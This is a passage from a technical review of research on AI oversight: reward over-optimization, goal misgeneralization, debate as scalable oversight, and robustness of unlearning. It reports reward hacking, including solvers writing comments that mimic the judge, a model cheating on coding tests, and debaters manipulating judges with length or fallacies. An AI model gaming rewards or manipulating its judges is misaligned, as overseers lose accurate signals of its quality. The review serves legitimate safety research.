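This swap also needs a comparison run with random rewards, to show how much of the gain depends on the rewards being correct. Some language-model tasks have a true reward. For example, a program can check the final answer to a maths problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 29.1 points, while training it on random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Only 7.7 points of the gain therefore depended on the rewards being correct.

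The random-reward gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition, and two other model families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* lists three possible explanations. First, the training algorithm limits the size of each update, and this limit may strengthen a habit of code-style reasoning that Qwen already had. Second, Qwen may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. Third, stronger models may improve under almost any reward, since some models outside the Qwen family gained too. The question is still open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

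*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three kinds of floor: random rewards, inverted rewards given only for wrong answers, and rewards for matching a wrong answer that the model itself often gives. A model that improves even under inverted rewards is not learning from the reward.

How much the true reward helps also depends on the model being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took versions of an OLMo 2 model saved at different stages of its training and trained each on synthetic maths problems. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions did improve with correct rewards, and at still later stages some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. A team that tested the true reward only on an early version might conclude that rewarding correct answers doesn't work, when the model had too little prior training to benefit.

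### A gold model in place of human judgment

Even when a perfect judgment is available, it may be too expensive to use at every step of training. The post *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes how, when a cheaper reward model is trained instead, the policy learns to exploit the mistakes that model makes on unfamiliar behaviour. If this goes far enough, the learned score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Measuring over-optimization with people would take a huge number of human judgments, because the effects are small and the measurements have to be repeated many times.

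In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT chatbot, and treated its scores as the true reward. For each pair of replies, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used 100,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The comparisons contained no labelling errors, so any drop in gold score came from the proxy and from optimizing against it.

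They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same replies. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

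which is about 6 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score reaches 1.25 at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value of zero at d = 5. The proxy score keeps rising, so a team that could see only the proxy would think the policy was still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

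Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimizing against them hurt the gold score less. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to replies unlike those the proxy trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing the distance worked no better than stopping early.

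The formula also gives a reason to collect comparisons throughout training, as the Pong result suggested. Suppose a team splits the training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so the extra rounds add βd log k. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left the testing to others.

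They found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

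Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the gain, in a simplified model where each reply has an independent, normally distributed reward. With a standard deviation of σ, a limit of K on the KL divergence, and a probability p that any given reply suits the prompt, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the bound, so even a perfect fitting procedure would leave a gap. But the proof assumes that comparing some replies reveals nothing about the others, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that carry over to other replies.

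Over-optimization can happen without a separate reward model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization formula from reinforcement learning fitted them too. That study had no gold reward model, so it measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished outputs.

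A gold reward model only approximates human judgment, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study. Their curves measure the damage from differences between the proxy and the gold model, but not from differences between the gold model and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. A gold model with the same blind spot as the human evaluators would count this as success. The gold model and the proxies were also both built on GPT-3, so they may share errors. If so, the true damage would be greater than the curves show. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the two, which may help, but they left tests with human preferences to future work.

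### When the reward is correct and the goal is still wrong

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. There was no reward model and no human error. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right.

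When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was the goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a different goal.

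To check what the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one went straight through in all 114 cases. The system's critic, a learned part that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect, gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Even with the true reward, the system depended on a learned estimate of value, which was wrong outside the training levels.

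*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and added a baseline in which the coin was invisible. The agent scored almost the same as it did with a visible coin, so it was mostly hitting coins by accident on its way to the end.

In both studies, more varied training levels reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere at test time. CoinRun counts as a concept failure if the team tests only the reward, because the method fails even with a perfect one, but it counts as an implementation failure in the training levels if the team tests those too.

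Replacing the learned reward with the true one would remove the damage that Gao and colleagues measured, because that damage comes from over-optimization, in which the policy scores well on a training reward that is wrong. The swap would not help the CoinRun agent, which shows goal misgeneralization. In that failure, the reward is already right, but the policy scores badly on it in new settings. A system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and then the swap would recover only part of the loss.

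Sometimes the training data do contain the information the agent needs. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent collects apples for points and can pick up shields, which protect against monsters but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields worked well enough during training. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes.

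*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces the usual training objective, maximizing average reward, with minimizing the largest regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. Rare levels have little effect on average reward. But an agent that always runs right has a large regret on any level with the coin in the middle, so such levels would dominate training under the new objective. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under the usual objective but not under the new one. In its grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

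A correct reward can also fail when the training and test tasks are alike. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tested GPT-4o mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. When a prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them without that prompt. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and the researchers think the model learned from the reasoning as well as the answers. The training set had only 146 examples, and the same training reduced cheating in two models that already cheated often. The researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

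It can be hard to tell whether a deployed chatbot's reward or its generalization failed. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that the training may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the feedback was wrong. To help separate these explanations, the team could correct the labels on the same training questions and retrain the model. If the advice stopped, the original labels were at fault. If it continued, the team would probably need to add harmful questions to the training set, with correct labels.

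## Expert debaters and better judges in debate experiments

A team can correct its labels only if somebody can tell good answers from bad ones. Debate is a method of supervising AI on questions where nobody can do that unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the debate and decides which is right. The verdict then becomes the training reward. The judge has to recognise when one debater has exposed a flaw in the other's case, but doesn't have to be able to answer the question.

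Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact they might not have known to ask about. The debate is zero-sum, so both debaters have a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm for a given setting.

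Researchers can idealize debate by replacing the debaters with skilled people or near-perfect players, replacing the judge with a better one, or showing the judge evidence that normally only the debaters see. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, when the rater can't tell true answers from false ones.

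The experiments also need an answer key to score the judge against. In a test design called sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system to try to match a group of experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) replaced the experts with fixed ground-truth labels, and most other debate experiments also use an answer key. This saves the cost of hiring experts but limits the tests to questions with settled answers.

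### What perfect debaters could achieve

Irving and colleagues worked out what debate could do in principle by borrowing from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. They treated the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system supplies a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle the class NP. In debate, Alice wins on question q with judge H if

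∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ that lets her answer whatever Bob says at each turn so that the judge ends up agreeing with her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

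Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, which is far too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many there are below half a trillion, which gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime, and until then has only had to add and subtract. The judge may not need to read much of the debate, since *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

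The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, so it gives them unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half Alice miscounted. The theorem also assumes that the judge is always right about the simple final step and that the debate can run for as many turns as the argument needs. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The theorem is in effect a theoretical oracle ablation, with perfect debaters and a limited judge. It shows that a judge's limits alone don't rule the method out, but it doesn't show how well real debaters would do.

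The one completed experiment in *AI safety via debate* came close to this ideal on a very simple task. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, which saw nothing else. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from six random pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the pixels instead, each searching through 10,000 simulated games per move with full access to the judge, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures.

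The rules mattered a lot. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. The researchers think this is because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright. The debaters were near-perfect, so some of the remaining failures seem to come from the rules of the game.

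### Skilled people in place of AI debaters

Arguments in ordinary language are much harder to optimize than pixels, so some researchers have used skilled people as stand-ins for future AI debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotes. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop. A scoring rule rewarded judges for being confident and right and penalized them for each extra round.

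The researchers then ran the same experiment with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant and people as judges. The judges' accuracy was:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

If the experiment had used only GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, it would have suggested that an opponent adds nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, so the effect of having an opponent was 12 points larger with skilled people. However, only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant. The researchers also added consultancy and the AI debaters months after they had begun collecting human debates, so the conditions differed in more than the debaters.

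Consultancy worked less well with skilled people than with GPT-4 because the people were better liars. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also debated poorly, with 35% of the text it quoted repeating earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people.

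Unlike replacing labels or features, replacing the debaters with experts improves the dishonest debater as well as the honest one. The score can therefore go down, so the replacement tests the claim that lies are harder to defend. Michael and colleagues' results support this claim, but they warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that a stronger debater would find.

The researchers put the ceiling at about 92.5%, because the answer key contained errors. After each debate, the debaters rated the official answer, calling it arguable in 10% of cases and wrong in about 3%. The researchers counted each arguable case as half right. On this estimate, skilled debaters closed 6 of the 14.5 percentage points between AI debate and the ceiling, or about 41%. The ceiling may be higher, since debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had intended.

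In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest human debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Investigators who audit AI models make the same mistake. Judges missed a clear argument in 38% of the misjudged debates and stopped after one round in 25%. These percentages come from only about two dozen debates, and a debate can count in several categories, but they suggest that better debaters and more patient judges could each recover some of the lost accuracy.

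### Why earlier human debates did not help

A year earlier, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, had also used QuALITY and human-written arguments, and found no benefit. They took existing arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer and hired professional writers to rebut them, with a bonus whenever the judge chose the writer's side. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. The remaining judgments were errors or abstentions. None of the differences was significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure didn't reveal a benefit either. Poor writing probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the correct answer higher than those for the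 incorrect one.

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the different results:

- **Length.** Parrish and colleagues' debates ended after one rebuttal. In the later study, the judge could always ask for another round, so debaters had to expect someone to challenge a false claim.
- **Interaction.** The later judges could ask questions and say what they currently believed.
- **Hidden text.** Parrish and colleagues' judges could look through the story themselves, within a limit of five minutes per judgment. The later judges saw only the quotes that debaters chose, on average 3.5% of the story.

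The two studies also measured different things, so both results can be correct. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the same quotes with or without the arguments, so they tested only what the arguments added to the evidence. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and in debate the opponent could supply evidence that the other side had left out.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, with AI models as both debaters and judges, support the explanation based on hidden text. On three of their nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. The judge also answered alone, without the article as a baseline and with it as a ceiling. The judge's accuracy with debate fell between the two. On the tasks where nothing was hidden, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Changing the number of turns made little difference, which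 counts against the explanation based on length, at least for AI debaters not trained to debate.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Human debaters also exposed a problem that better debating did not remove. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters tried several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, for example, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and then argue over one of them. When debaters changed what an earlier statement meant, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater who didn't know how the debate had continued after that statement.

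They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks a number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But the dishonest debater can keep splitting the range in this way, and finding the false claim each time would amount to factoring the number.

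Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real judge, since the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. On the physics questions, they could not find a reliable difference between the two. In their recipe, the dishonest debater repeatedly makes claims that sound relevant and have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could undermine them. Two of them already had around 30 steps each when less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to rule correctly.

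Debaters with unlimited computing power would find the false step in an obfuscated argument, so the PSPACE result doesn't reveal the problem. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI debaters would have shortcuts that let them guide a judge through enormous arguments. They now think that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters could settle disputes by quoting a story.

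Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the honest side no longer has to find the false step. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
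4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to check. Alice scores points if Bob's estimates turn out to be inconsistent with his later ones, or with the person's judgment, in the direction she named.

Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that each has a 99% chance of being true but that exactly one is false, so her conclusion fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so in practice that number must be far smaller than 100.

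An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all five of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 5. Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With four levels and a ρ of 5, it is only 1/3,125.

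The method takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. Arguments in which every step must hold don't meet this condition, and in Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, nearly every step often had to hold. If Alice can't find a stable way to split a true argument, the method rejects that argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method still guards against false arguments. They also corrected the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability with the wrong kind of probability.

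### Critics who know more than the judge

In code and logic tasks, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a debater has no hidden evidence to supply. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate still helps in such tasks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer model wrote an answer, a critic (another copy of the same model) said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

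The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also read samples of the judges' replies to see how often a judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
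|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three pairs in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

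On all three successful pairs, almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and the verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. This is further evidence that longer debates don't explain why some experiments succeed, although Elasky and colleagues didn't test rebuttals in training.

Because both conditions failed on the same two pairs, the results can't show whether each is necessary. An oracle critic that always gave the correct verdict with a sound reason could help separate the two conditions. If the gpt-oss judge still didn't improve, its failure to check the critic's claims would be the problem. If it did improve, the original critic would have been too weak.

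### Human judges and weaker AI judges

Irving and colleagues had worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, in which case better debaters wouldn't help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) kept the AI debaters the same and changed the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people chose a statement, took part in a debate or consultancy, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

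For people judging a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. When several people's judgments were combined, with more weight on confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had no planted beliefs. In another test, the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, and debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

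The study gives some reason to use human judges, but the comparison is less direct than the title suggests. Most of the AI judges without planted beliefs started at around 85% accuracy or higher, so they had less room to improve. Those with planted beliefs may have kept them because they were following their instructions. People improved more, but after the debate they were still less accurate than Sonnet 4 without a planted belief.

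Human judges can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. Some debates were plain, and in others one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or framing that creates an early impression. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only the manipulated arguments that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would also favour the arguments that sway judges.

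### What happens when debaters train to win

Most of these experiments tested debaters that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts, so they could not show how the debaters would learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. In one version, the judge scored solutions directly. In another, the trained model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. For a ceiling, they replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer. The highest accuracy on new problems was:

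| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which the researchers think matters more, since a team without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy fell because the solver learned tricks such as adding comments written to look like the judge's own. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed the same kind of over-optimization.

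The researchers also deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Debate with one critique became much less reliable, but letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore help during training with a weak judge, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them in testing.

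In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

They then tested how much a better critic could help by keeping the solutions fixed and using the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic can evidently learn to tell which solutions are correct, so the difficulty is in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge is too hard to persuade or that its verdicts are too noisy for the critic to learn from. Giving the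 same critic a stronger judge would test that explanation.

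## A perfectly filtered model as the target for unlearning

Unlike training with labels, rewards or debates, unlearning tries to remove something a model has learned. For example, a company might want its chatbot to lose whatever it learned about biological weapons during pretraining and keep everything else. It could filter that material out of the training data beforehand, but doing so accurately is impractical at the scale of pretraining. Developers therefore usually work on the finished model. They collect a forget set, with examples of the unwanted ability, and a retain set, with examples of what the model should still do. They then fine-tune the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

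The removed ability tends to come back. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on the unwanted material and measure how quickly the ability returns. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports such a test on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, after a common unlearning method called negative preference optimization. The test used biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, the model got 74% of the questions wrong, about the same as guessing among four options. The error rate fell to 49% after three passes over the relearning data, and to 37% when the relearning set grew to 60 examples.

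Ideally, the unlearned model would be like one that had never seen the unwanted data. Developers could get that model by filtering the data and training again from scratch, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. A filtered model is therefore an oracle in the sense used so far, and researchers can build one only in experiments small enough to train the model twice.

### Matching a model that never learned Korean

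Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used a filtered model to find out whether the usual approach would work if it hit its target exactly. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter reference model on two billion tokens (word fragments), half English and half Korean. They pretrained a second model of the same design on the English half alone. This is the filtered model.
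2. They trained the reference model to copy the filtered model's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was close to zero.
3. They fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They repeated this with ten learning rates and took the attacker's best result at each point.

After the second step, the reference model's predictions on Korean text were almost the same as those of a model that had never learned the language. But in the relearning test, it regained Korean far faster than the filtered model learned it, at every learning rate.

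The arithmetic version used 300-million-parameter models. The reference model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, as equations and as word problems, mixed with English web text. The filtered model's training data had extra English text in place of multiplication and division. As before, the reference model learned to match the filtered model but then quickly recovered its ability to multiply and divide.

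This is a concept failure. An ordinary unlearning method has to guess how a model that doesn't know Korean would respond to it, so a poor result might mean that it guessed badly. Here the researchers supplied the right response to every passage and the method still failed, so better guesses can't fix it.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same filtered model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the two models are the student and the teacher. The fresh student relearned Korean about as slowly as the filtered model. Both students had the same teacher, text and training objective, so the difference in relearning speed comes from their starting weights. The small mismatch that remained after copying can't explain it, since the fresh student also matched its teacher only approximately. The Korean text used for copying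 didn't teach the fresh student the language, because the teacher had not learned Korean.

The experiment therefore shows that changing a model's outputs is not enough to remove an ability its weights already hold, even with a perfectly filtered model as the target. It does not rule out unlearning in general.

### From the oracle to a method that developers could use

No developer has a filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They tried three methods. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards uniform guessing. RMU changes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random direction. Each suppresses the unwanted ability well enough to serve as a teacher, and the researchers distilled each suppressed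 model into a fresh one. Together with the earlier experiment, this gives four combinations:

| Source of the target outputs | Old weights | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Relearns quickly | Relearns about as slowly as the filtered model |
| Ordinary unlearning | Relearns quickly | Relearns much more slowly, sometimes almost as slowly as the filtered model |

(The combination of ordinary unlearning and old weights involves no copying and is just the unlearned model.) Replacing the perfect target with an attainable one reduces robustness somewhat, but keeping the old weights reduces it far more. The quality of the teacher still matters. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher solved 62% of the wanted problems and 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the student trained on RMU's outputs was less robust.

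Training a fresh student costs about as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper compromise. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), suppresses the ability, damages the suppressed model's weights, and then repairs the damage by distilling from the undamaged copy. The damaged weights are

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

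The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the amount of noise. The comparison of UNDO with other methods used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so the student started with 40% of each old weight plus 6% of a random one. If both are 1, the student starts with random weights. Repair continues until the student reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

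They measured robustness after the relearning test, as the share of the gap closed between the ordinary unlearned model and the filtered model. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation spent on repair, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness using 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain.

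UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs a decision about every document. That may matter more to a developer than the modest saving in computation. UNDO still needs a large amount of unlabelled text for the repair. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

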